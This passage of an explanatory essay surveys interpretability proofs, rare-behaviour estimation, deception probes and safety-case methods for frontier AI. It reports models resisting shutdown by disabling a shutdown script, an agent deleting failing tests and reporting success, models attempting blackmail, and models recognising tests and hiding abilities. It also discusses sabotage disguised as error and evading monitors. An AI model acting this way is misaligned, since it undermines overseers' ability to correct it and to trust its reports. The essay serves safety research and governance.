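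These facts let a proof check combinations of three numbers instead of four. Suppose the input is 31, 7, 50, 20. Because the output is a weighted mixture, the model must be correct on this input if it is correct on every simpler input that ends in 20, contains 50, and includes at most one of 31 and 7. An even shorter proof groups together all the numbers well below the largest and assumes the worst case for them.

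| Proof | Computation (operations) | Guaranteed accuracy (average of 151 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Group small numbers together, and track what parts of the model have in common | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Group small numbers together, but treat those parts separately | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Also replace one part with a crude approximation | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |

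The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and the guarantee falls by less than five percentage points. The models are equally accurate in every row. The guarantee weakens because each shortcut means the proof must allow for mistakes the models do not make.

Knowing more about the model can recover some of the loss. Suppose two parts of a model both depend on the same number. When the number is large, the first part adds 10 points to the score of the right answer and the second adds none. When it is small, the reverse happens. The total is always 10, but a proof that takes the worst case for each part separately can guarantee only 0. Avoiding this kind of mistake raised the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same amount of computation.

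*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) proposes that researchers also use such proofs to grade explanations of a model. A more accurate explanation allows a tighter bound, and a simpler one allows a shorter proof. Most interpretability methods lack a test this strict. Readable features, for example, are a weaker test, because a sparse autoencoder can produce them even from a random network.

### Small errors that add up

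The main obstacle to shorter proofs was the part of each model that looked like noise. When researchers do not know how small errors combine, the proof has to assume that they combine as badly as possible. Suppose there are 100 errors of 0.01 each, any of which may count for or against the right answer. If the errors are independent, they typically add up to about 0.1, but the proof has to allow for a total of 1. If the right answer leads by 0.5, the model will almost never make a mistake, but the proof cannot rule one out on any input.

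Gross and colleagues met this problem when they simplified several of the matrices that determine how much weight each number gets. The actual error was small, but they could not rule out an error orders of magnitude larger, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why noise stays small, and if so, better proof-writing would not help.

Extra layers make the problem worse. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to build a proof for a language model from a crosscoder, which is a sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once. Before this, someone had to write a proof by hand for each model and task. Let ε be the largest possible error after a given layer *l*, let *K* be the most that the layer can magnify a difference in its input, and let δ be the new error that comes from describing the layer through the crosscoder's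 features. Then

$$\varepsilon_l\le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1}+\delta_l.$$

If every layer can double the existing error and add a new error of 0.001, the upper bound on the error after 20 layers is about 1,000, which is too large to be a useful guarantee.

The researchers tried this on a model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. They obtained meaningful bounds within single layers but not for the whole model. Some of the error arose because several features often act on the same neuron, and the strongest supplied only about 30% of the total. Changing how they trained the crosscoder raised this share to 60% with almost no loss in reconstruction quality. They still consider the method impractical for large models. They also summarise an earlier follow-up that had more success with small networks that perform group operations, such as adding hours on a clock. For those networks,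 a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound for a proof of the same length.

### Estimating behaviour from weights

Gross and colleagues suggested replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their project, is pursuing this idea. It wants to estimate from a model's weights how often the model would do something catastrophic, even if nobody has seen it do so. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

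ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the potential advantage. Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions, and each holds on one input in a million. If they are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Someone who knows this structure can measure each condition separately and estimate the probability from about three million samples, whereas waiting to observe a catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸.

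The estimate depends heavily on the independence assumption. If one trigger sets off all three conditions, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. ARC thinks that whenever such an assumption fails, there is a structural reason, and that an algorithm given a description of the structure can correct the estimate. ARC doesn't expect people to understand these descriptions, which could be as long and unreadable as the model itself. A safety reviewer would therefore have to trust the algorithm without understanding how it reached a particular estimate.

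Early results were mixed. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) used transformers of one to four layers to compare methods that extrapolate from a model's activations with methods that search for inputs likely to cause the rare output. Both did better than random sampling. The search methods did best, but they depend on finding such inputs.

ARC has since beaten sampling on networks with random weights. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, published in May 2026, describes an algorithm that tracks averages, spreads and correlations from layer to layer without running the network on any input. The calculation for one neuron shows the idea. If the neuron's input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and the neuron replaces negative values with zero, its average output is

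$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\approx 0.4\sigma.$$

On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, the algorithm sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. It also sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than sampling could measure, with an error below 30%. But it relies on random weights. Training creates patterns that these simple statistics miss, and ARC acknowledges that the method will have no practical use until it can handle trained networks.

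ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained models released in January 2026, shows how difficult that step is. One family of models has to find the position of the second-largest number in a list, which language models with billions of parameters can do easily. The smallest model in the family has 10 parameters and makes a mistake about once in 13,000 inputs, and ARC derived this error rate almost exactly from the weights. ARC also more or less fully understood a model with 32 parameters, but not the next one it studied closely, which has 432. ARC worked out what five of that model's 16 neurons do, such as tracking the largest number so far, but could not turn this into a good estimate of the model's accuracy.

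### What a proof leaves open

A developer who could prove things about a large model would still have to choose what to prove. Gross and colleagues can bound any aspect of performance that has a formal specification. There is such a specification for "outputs the largest number" but not for "does not deceive its operators".

The hypothetical company could try a narrower property, such as "the agent reports that all tests passed only if the test program recorded no failures". A computer can check this, but an agent that deletes a failing test and then reports success would satisfy it. The company could prove the property and still be wrong to conclude that the agent is honest.

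ARC's plans contain a larger version of this gap. In ARC's simplest scheme, a "catastrophe detector" built from language models labels each output as catastrophic or not, and the developer estimates how often it will apply the "catastrophic" label. If the model is smarter than the detector, it may find ways to cause a catastrophe that the detector labels as harmless. Even an excellent estimate would then show only that the detector rarely labels an output catastrophic. ARC has ideas for dealing with this, but an ARC researcher who recently surveyed its work called the question of what to align a model to the most neglected part of the agenda.

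A proof also depends on which inputs it covers. Gross and colleagues assumed that every list of four numbers was equally likely. A developer can't calculate from a model's weights how often people ask for help with homework or with a cyberattack, so they have to measure it. The ARC researcher considers such measurements safe because the world's data, unlike a model's weights, hasn't been optimised to look good to us. That is reasonable for ordinary users but less so for attackers, who can change their prompts after the developer has taken the measurements.

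An average can also hide important failures. The models that find the largest number are 99.92% accurate, but a typical one still gets about 13,400 inputs wrong. A single such failure could be enough for a model to sabotage its developer, if someone can find the input that causes it or that input arises at the wrong moment.

### The case for measurable tasks

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* why it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team was disappointed with progress in this work, including its own. Dictionaries of features left errors that showed no sign of disappearing. When researchers disabled one component of a model, other components often compensated, which made experiments hard to interpret. Agents added complexity because they use tools and act over many steps.

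Meanwhile, models had begun to show behaviour that safety researchers had only imagined, such as acting differently when they recognise a test. Researchers could usefully study this behaviour directly, without a full account of the network. The team also thought that very capable AI might arrive within two to five years, which made research with quick results more attractive.

The team now judges a method by how well it does on what it calls a proxy task, a measurable task that stands in for the real goal. Success on a good proxy task would convince the researchers that they had come closer to that goal. One example is the exercise in which teams searched for a hidden goal in a Claude model. The researchers try the simplest methods first, and would judge ambitious reverse-engineering by proxy tasks too.

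One of their examples used no interpretability tools. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems when it learned that it would soon be shut down, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied. A theory of the network's internals would have taken far longer to develop and might have added nothing.

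### The case for deeper understanding

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) argues that AI urgently needs scientific theories. He suggests that denying this is like saying structural engineers do not need models of wind shear. He also thinks neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, because people built them and can inspect every part.

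Potts thinks the strongest criticism of interpretability is that it has not made AI much safer so far. When a version of GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the instructions. As far as the public knows, no analysis of the model's internals played a part. If his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, Potts would rely on large teams of adversarial testers for now. But he would also invest seriously in interpretability, because he expects behavioural tests to start failing as the stakes rise and the situations become more adversarial.

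In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a reply to the DeepMind team, OpenAI interpretability researcher Leo Gao gives a reason more directly relevant to safety cases: understanding why a method works makes it easier to predict which changes would break it. For example, someone who has fixed a program by trying settings at random has no idea when the fault will return.

Gao also argues that ambitious work does have measurable goals. Researchers can remove everything from a model except the parts that supposedly explain a behaviour, and check whether the behaviour survives. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest versions of this test, which leaves plenty of room to measure progress. Gao's team has explained some simple behaviours with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels, whereas a well-known 2022 explanation of a similarly complex behaviour needed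 more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each. But Gao's team trained new models to be simple inside, and has not yet shown that this approach works on existing models.

A commenter on Gao's essay doubts that anyone can reach full understanding, because answering even one question about a model with certainty would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the network changes the answer. If researchers settle for only more reliable answers, the commenter sees little difference between the ambitious approach and the pragmatic one.

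### Will it work on a more capable model?

The two sides' most useful disagreement is over whether a method that works today will work on a more capable model. Nanda and colleagues expect the first truly dangerous systems to resemble current language models to some degree. They see success on today's most relevant models as one of the best available, though imperfect, predictors of what will work later.

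Some of their own examples show how it can fail. Gemini stopped resisting shutdown when given a clear instruction, but when the research organisation Palisade later gave the same instruction to some of OpenAI's Codex models, they still occasionally resisted. The explanation that was right for Gemini therefore did not cover every model. In the hidden-goal exercise, the auditors' data included some obviously suspicious training documents, so finding the goal could amount to a clever text search. Nanda and colleagues doubt that this would work on a real hidden goal.

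The choice of task can also determine whether a method appears to work. When Anthropic's researchers steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from evaluation awareness, many steering directions completely stopped the model from mentioning tests but did not make it more likely to attempt blackmail. All of these directions succeeded when judged by what the model wrote, but seemed to have no effect on its behaviour. The researchers had to investigate further to decide which measure to believe, and the answer could be different for a future model.

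Nanda and colleagues have a partial defence in that they mainly want to learn which methods are worth using, and do not expect findings about one model to hold for the next. This is a sensible way to choose research, but a safety case needs its interpretation of a specific model to be correct.

Supporters of deeper understanding can point to one modest success. Gross and colleagues studied the internals of one model in detail, and the same explanation held for the other 150. They also tested their approach on 604 more models that handled lists of other lengths. But these were all one-layer models of the same design. Across larger differences between models, deeper understanding has no better record than the pragmatic approach. ARC analyzed its 10-parameter model by checking each region of possible inputs separately, but the number of regions grows exponentially as models get deeper, and this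 approach was no longer feasible at 432 parameters.

Proofs do have the advantage that their failures are easier to notice. The worst proof for the number-finding models guaranteed an accuracy of 0.0003%, which is plainly too low to reassure anyone. In one group of proofs, the guarantee also tended to be weaker for models that fitted the explanation less well, so a developer who applied the same proof to a new model could have seen that something had changed. Gao hopes for this kind of warning. By contrast, a deception probe that no longer works still returns ordinary-looking scores. ARC's estimates fall in between, because an estimate that wrongly assumes independence can look just as precise as a correct one.

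A developer can sometimes get this kind of warning from a much smaller theory that explains the tool rather than the model. Google DeepMind's simplest misuse probe missed nearly all attacks in very long prompts because it averaged its score over the whole prompt. Averaging will dilute short attacks in the same way on the next Gemini model, however that model represents cyberattacks. A developer cannot similarly calculate whether the next model's lies will still show up along the direction that a deception probe reads.

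## Proposals and rules on what decision-makers must understand

A developer's researchers may know exactly where a probe fails, but an executive or a regulator usually makes the final decision on whether to release a model, often after reading a summary. If the summary leaves out what the researchers know about the probe, their knowledge doesn't improve the decision.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, propose a way for decision-makers to show that they understand what they are approving. They argue that a good safety case used to be enough to show that its writers understood the system. They think this is no longer safe to assume, because developers are under pressure to release systems quickly and AI can now write a coherent-looking safety case that no person understands. They take their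 idea of understanding from the philosopher Catherine Elgin, who holds that people understand a subject when they have a connected body of information about it that rests on facts, responds to evidence and lets them draw new conclusions.

### What a decision-maker has to grasp

The method asks whether the decision-maker understands four things:

- *The safety justification:* the claims, arguments and evidence that the system is safe.
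- *The system in context:* what the system consists of and where people will use it.
- *The decision:* what it is for, and what happens if it is wrong.
- *The choice of decision:* why this is the right question to decide, and what the alternatives are.

A mistake about the last of these can make the other three irrelevant. For example, an executive may understand why a coding agent is safe enough to deploy across the whole company but never have considered giving it to ten engineers first.

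The organisation's experts write the Understanding Basis, which explains why the available understanding is sufficient for the decision. It contains the safety case, along with checks that the argument is consistent, rests on evidence, is not undermined by its simplifications, and either agrees with outside sources or explains why it does not. Barrett and colleagues also tell the experts to look for "pathological coherence", which can occur when a safety case leaves out inconvenient facts.

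The decision-maker writes the Personal Understanding Statement, which claims that her own understanding is sufficient. She supports it by demonstrating five abilities. For the hypothetical company's deception probe, the tests might look like this:

| Ability | Possible test |
|---|---|
| Explain | Describe, without help from an AI, what it means that the probe never fired in 10,000 trial tasks |
| Reason | Trace the steps from that result to the claim that the agent does not lie, and name the weakest |
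| Predict | Say how the probe will perform on next year's model |
| Challenge | Find the flaw in a plausible AI-written defence of the probe |
| Revise | Say how the claim would have to change if the probe missed lies about code |

The best answer to the prediction question is probably that nobody knows. An executive who says this understands the evidence better than one who confidently predicts 90%, so a test like this can reward knowledge of a tool's limits without requiring a theory of the tool.

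The decision-maker may also defer to experts if she explains why she trusts them. She lists everything she does not understand and states whether the decision depends on each item. In one of the paper's examples, she knows what role an evaluation plays but not how it works internally. She does not need to learn how it works if only the result matters to her decision.

This is reasonable for a tool with a good record on the cases in question. An executive who relies on Google DeepMind's misuse probes does not need to know how they average their scores. The gap in understanding matters for a deception probe on a new model, because the result means little without a reason to think that the probe can detect that model's lies. Barrett and colleagues describe a chief executive who defers to a technology chief, who defers to a head of research, who defers to the safety engineers, and they leave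 open how the chief executive could justify such a chain. Deferring does not provide the missing understanding if the engineers do not know why the probe works either.

### Simplifications that are true enough

Every safety case contains simplifications. Elgin uses the term "felicitous falsehood" for a simplification that is not literally true but is true enough to reveal something important. Physicists often treat air as an ideal gas, whose molecules take up no space and do not attract one another. No such gas exists, but the idea explains why air thermometers work, and the errors it introduces are small enough for most purposes. Unlike a felicitous falsehood, a useful assumption may turn out to be true.

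Interpretability researchers simplify in a similar way when they describe a concept as a direction in a model's activations. Suppose that the company's probe reads a direction *w* of length one, and that a certain kind of lie shifts the activations by a distance *s* at an angle θ to *w*. The probe's score then rises by

$$s\cos\theta.$$

At an angle of 30°, the probe still picks up 87% of the shift. If half the shift is enough to trigger the alarm, the probe will catch every kind of lie within 60° of *w*. But in a model with 4,096 activations per layer, two random directions are almost at right angles, so the probe would typically pick up less than 2% of the shift.

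Whether "deception is a direction" is true enough depends on the decision it informs. The simplification does little harm if the probe is only an extra alarm. It may also be true enough for a narrow claim about false test reports, because the company can identify false reports by rerunning the tests and then measure how far those reports shift the probe's score.

The simplification is much riskier if the company wants to claim that its agent has no hidden tendency to deceive anyone. The company would then have to know that no relevant kind of lie has a direction far from *w*, but it cannot measure the angle for lies it has never seen. Boxo and colleagues found many separate deception directions, which is a further reason for doubt. Under the method of Barrett and colleagues, the company would have to move "deception is a direction" from its list of acceptable simplifications to its list of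 defeaters.

### How Assurance 2.0 handles evidence and doubt

The Understanding Basis builds on Assurance 2.0, which Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby introduced in 2021. Users of Assurance 2.0 first check that the main claim follows if all the premises are true, and that every step has a side-claim stating its warrant. They then look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the argument. The developer must answer each one or change the safety case. If a doubt remains, the developer must assess the risk it poses, tell the decision-maker about it and have the decision-maker accept it. The aim is to leave no credible doubt that could overturn the conclusion. Users estimate confidence last, because a probability means little while the argument still has a gap.

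To weigh a piece of evidence *E* for a claim *C*, reviewers ask how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. One measure is

$$\log\frac{P(E\mid C)}{P(E\mid \text{not }C)}.$$

Suppose a model fails a test of its ability to evade oversight. A model without the ability would fail 95% of the time, and a model that had it and tried its best would fail 10% of the time. The failure is 9.5 times as likely if the model lacks the ability. Now suppose half of the capable models would fail on purpose. Capable models as a group would fail 55% of the time, and the ratio drops to 1.7. More tests of the same kind would not help much, because a model that hid its ability once would probably do so again. Interpretability evidence that the model had not recognised the test could make the failure stronger evidence that it lacks the ability, but only if the interpretability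 tool could reliably detect such recognition.

### An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) applies Assurance 2.0 to an argument that Google DeepMind published about Gemini 2.5 Pro. Scheming here means covertly pursuing aims that the developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that to cause severe harm this way, a model would need both stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans and at least a basic awareness of its own situation. It used behavioural tests to argue that Gemini did not have both.

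Six reviewers spent about a day a week on the safety case for three months. They could not tell which decision it was supposed to support, or what counted as severe harm. "Internal deployment" might have meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers adopted their own threshold for severe harm, which included any single incident costing more than $1 billion.

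The reviewers also found examples of serious harm that required no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Both incidents were accidents, and the second loss falls below the reviewers' threshold, but they show that ordinary oversight can let a very harmful change through. So a model that disguised sabotage as a careless mistake might not need exceptional stealth.

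The reviewers found that DeepMind's tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini did badly on those particular tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use. They decided against publishing numerical ratios because these would have been too subjective and the tests overlapped. The two people who weighed the tests thought the exercise was good discipline but did not find its output directly useful.

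DeepMind tested its model's behaviour to support a claim about abilities inside the model. One of the reviewers' objections was that behavioural tests of a black box cannot, on their own, justify a decision with such high stakes. The reviewers asked for evidence about how the organisation develops and supervises its models, which other safety-critical industries require in addition to product tests. They did not argue that interpretability tools could provide the missing justification.

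The reviewers mainly advise developers to state what decision a safety case supports, describe the system and its surroundings, explain how harm could occur, and say what would make the case invalid. They advise other reviewers to work out for themselves how harm could occur before reading the developer's account, so that it does not limit their thinking. The review may have been harsh, since DeepMind might have meant its case only as research. The reviewers acknowledge this and say that the shortcomings reflect the state of the field.

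### Two trials of the method

The August paper by Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues also uses DeepMind's case, but from a customer's point of view. A team of four spent 12 weeks acting out a decision at RobotCorp, an imaginary company whose robots work alongside people. RobotCorp wants a Gemini coding agent to write the robots' software. The team soon found that it could not adopt DeepMind's argument unchanged, because the argument relied on oversight inside Google and covered only harms far larger than a robot maker could tolerate.

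The team therefore wrote its own safety case. Its top claim was that the agent had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months, with even one death counting as unacceptable. The team allowed a quarter of that risk, or 1 in 40,000, for scheming. Confirming this figure with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about 120,000 three-month periods without a failure, or 30,000 years of operation. The team relied instead on several layers of protection, including physical limits on the robots and code reviewers who would not at first see the agent's explanation of its own work. It had not yet gathered evidence that any of the new controls would work, and nobody had worked out why 1 in 10,000 was the right target.

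The team could not justify deploying the agent, so it changed the decision to whether RobotCorp should pay for further work on the controls. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues regard this as their main finding, because trying to justify their understanding led them to improve the system and ask a better question. The team also examined four possible felicitous falsehoods inherited from DeepMind's case, such as the idea that stealth in an AI is equivalent to stealth in a human. None qualified, so three became defeaters, and the team had already replaced the fourth. The team found further gaps through a comparison with British guidance on disloyal employees. For example, it had not considered that the agent might influence RobotCorp's staff.

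For a second trial, the researchers sketched how the method would apply to the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about superintelligent AI. They concluded that they could use the same framework, although most of the evidence would be indirect or theoretical.

The researchers devised tests of the five abilities but never gave them to anyone. Nobody knows whether executives would pass, whether they could pass by memorising answers, or whether those who passed would make better decisions. Writing the statements made team members admit gaps in their own understanding. But the team had support from the person who had developed the method, and the trial had no comparison group, so another team might have found the same problems by writing an ordinary safety case. Bloomfield co-created Assurance 2.0 and is an author of both 2026 papers, so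 neither paper shows how well it works without him.

Like RobotCorp, most companies that use a model cannot inspect its activations. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend that developers supply a safety case for the model as a component and state the conditions under which it holds, as makers of parts for cars and railways do. If that safety case relied on a probe, the conditions would have to include the kinds of task the developer had tested it on. RobotCorp could then see that a probe tested only on short chats would be little help with robot code.

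### The critique from York

Feakins and colleagues, of the University of York, believe that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without much of the practice behind it. The usual reason for using safety cases in AI is that they have worked in other dangerous industries, but this reason holds only if AI developers also adopt the techniques that made them work.

One of their examples is a published framework in which the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on test results. Safety engineers would expect an argument explaining why those results support the claim. A developer who concluded directly from a probe's negative result that a model is not deceptive would omit the same kind of argument, and a reviewer would have no stated reasoning to question.

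Feakins and colleagues also object to separate safety cases for individual stages such as pretraining, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another. They disagree with a suggestion that arguments about an organisation's safety culture matter only for weaker models, since a powerful and opaque system may depend even more on the people who run it. They want a safety case to begin with development and continue until the developer retires the system. Otherwise, it can become "paper safety", a document that approves a decision the company has already made.

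On this view, an interpretability tool could contribute well before the final audit. When a natural language autoencoder leads researchers to faulty training data, as one did with Claude Opus 4.6, the safety case could record what they changed in response. But the comparison with other industries is limited, because aircraft engineers can often calculate how a design change will affect safety, while AI developers can rarely do this for a change in training.

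### Persuading people outside the company

Even a decision-maker who understands the evidence may have to convince others. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that findings from inside a model will not convince them on their own. Suppose researchers train a component to report a model's predictions honestly, and it reports that a proposed action would be disastrous. If people cannot see how the action would cause harm, even after an explanation, Redwood expects them to reject expensive measures such as withdrawing the model, even if the method has excellent theoretical and experimental support.

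Redwood still sees uses for such tools. They could help researchers find an input that makes the model do something obviously bad, and the behaviour itself could then persuade people, though a sufficiently determined search might make any model look bad. The tools could also support one interpretation of behaviour that people have already seen, or help the company's staff decide how closely to supervise a model. A company could also commit in advance to act on a certain reading from the tools.

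Redwood Research offers no experiment to support this prediction about people. Patients do agree to surgery because of scans they cannot interpret, but surgeons have often been able to compare scans with what they found when they operated. Redwood makes a similar exception for internal readings that also predict a model's behaviour well. One reader took the essay as a challenge to interpretability researchers to communicate better. Another questioned Redwood's hope that a detector could be robust enough to train against, since a model might learn to hide its misalignment from the detector.

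Redwood is concerned with evidence that a model is dangerous, whereas a safety case has to show that it is safe. A suspicious reading is easier to use in a safety case because the burden of proof is on the developer, who has to answer the reading as a defeater even if it would not persuade the public. The burden of proof does not make a reassuring reading easier to use. If outsiders would not stop a release because a probe fired, they have little reason to allow one because the probe did not fire.

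In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of the evaluator METR argues that it is too early to talk mainly about verifying companies' safety claims, because most of those claims are too vague to confirm or refute. She wants companies and independent investigators to produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Other developers could then copy methods that work, and outside scientists could reach their own conclusions. Publication would also expose evaluators who were incompetent or too friendly to the company that gave them access.

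Cotra accepts that companies will need to withhold some information. When METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI's models and the AI company Hugging Face, it published an account of its methods but not its prompts or code. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues would accept more secrecy than Cotra considers ideal if developers disclose that the evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers. Withheld information can affect an assessment. When METR reviewed Anthropic's August report, examples missing from the public version lowered the reviewers' opinion of the company's monitoring.

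The company also decides how much access outside evaluators get. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised them "employee level" access, but the pilot programme appears much more restrictive.

Interpretability evidence is harder to make transparent than behavioural tests. Outsiders can often repeat a behavioural test by sending the same prompts to a public model, but they cannot repeat a probe reading without the model's activations. A developer could still publish the probe's scores on known lies and honest answers, its alarm threshold, and the cases it missed. Outsiders could not check the readings themselves, but they could judge whether the known lies resembled those the safety case was about.

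### What company rules ask for

According to Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets capability levels for misuse, AI research and misalignment. If a model stays below an alert threshold, DeepMind assumes that models it develops before the next regular test will too. A company can apply such thresholds without evidence from a model's internals. Anthropic's 2023 policy went further by raising the possibility of demonstrating safety mechanistically, though the company's later risk reports relied mainly on other evidence.

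An early version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework asked for "dependable evidence" that its most dangerous models were sufficiently aligned. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of a later version, objects that this rule didn't explain how to tell whether it was met or how much assurance was enough. It also calls some of the later version's standards for misalignment poor. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company began another rewrite in August 2026 and that its new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs.

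Laws in California and the European Union now apply to the largest models as well. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company assesses and reduces the risks that these laws cover. It applies to OpenAI's released models and, in some cases, to models that are used only inside the company and might get around human oversight.

In September 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

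*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, summarises the guidelines in detail. The documentation must cover alignment training, the secure environments in which models run, and monitoring. A second person looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, a step similar to the search for defeaters in Assurance 2.0. Senior leaders then review the case, and each can veto the run. The summary does not mention any test of whether those leaders understand what they are approving.

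The summary also does not mention any requirement for interpretability evidence. Teams must track whether models recognise tests and adjust their behaviour. This is one of the main things developers have used interpretability tools for, but the summary names no particular method. After a serious incident, researchers must run controlled experiments to find out how training produced the misbehaviour. This requires causal evidence about the model's training, but not about the tools that monitor the model.

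OpenAI asks for monitors that are highly sensitive to known kinds of misbehaviour, and training stops automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time. On the five-grade scale, this is a requirement for measured performance, so a team could apparently meet it with a probe that nobody can explain, as long as the probe catches those known kinds of misbehaviour. Aviation's tool qualification levels require more evidence about a tool when its errors could do more damage, but the September guidelines, as 卜 summarises them, set no such scale. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* again emphasised alignment, secure environments, blocking safeguards and monitoring.
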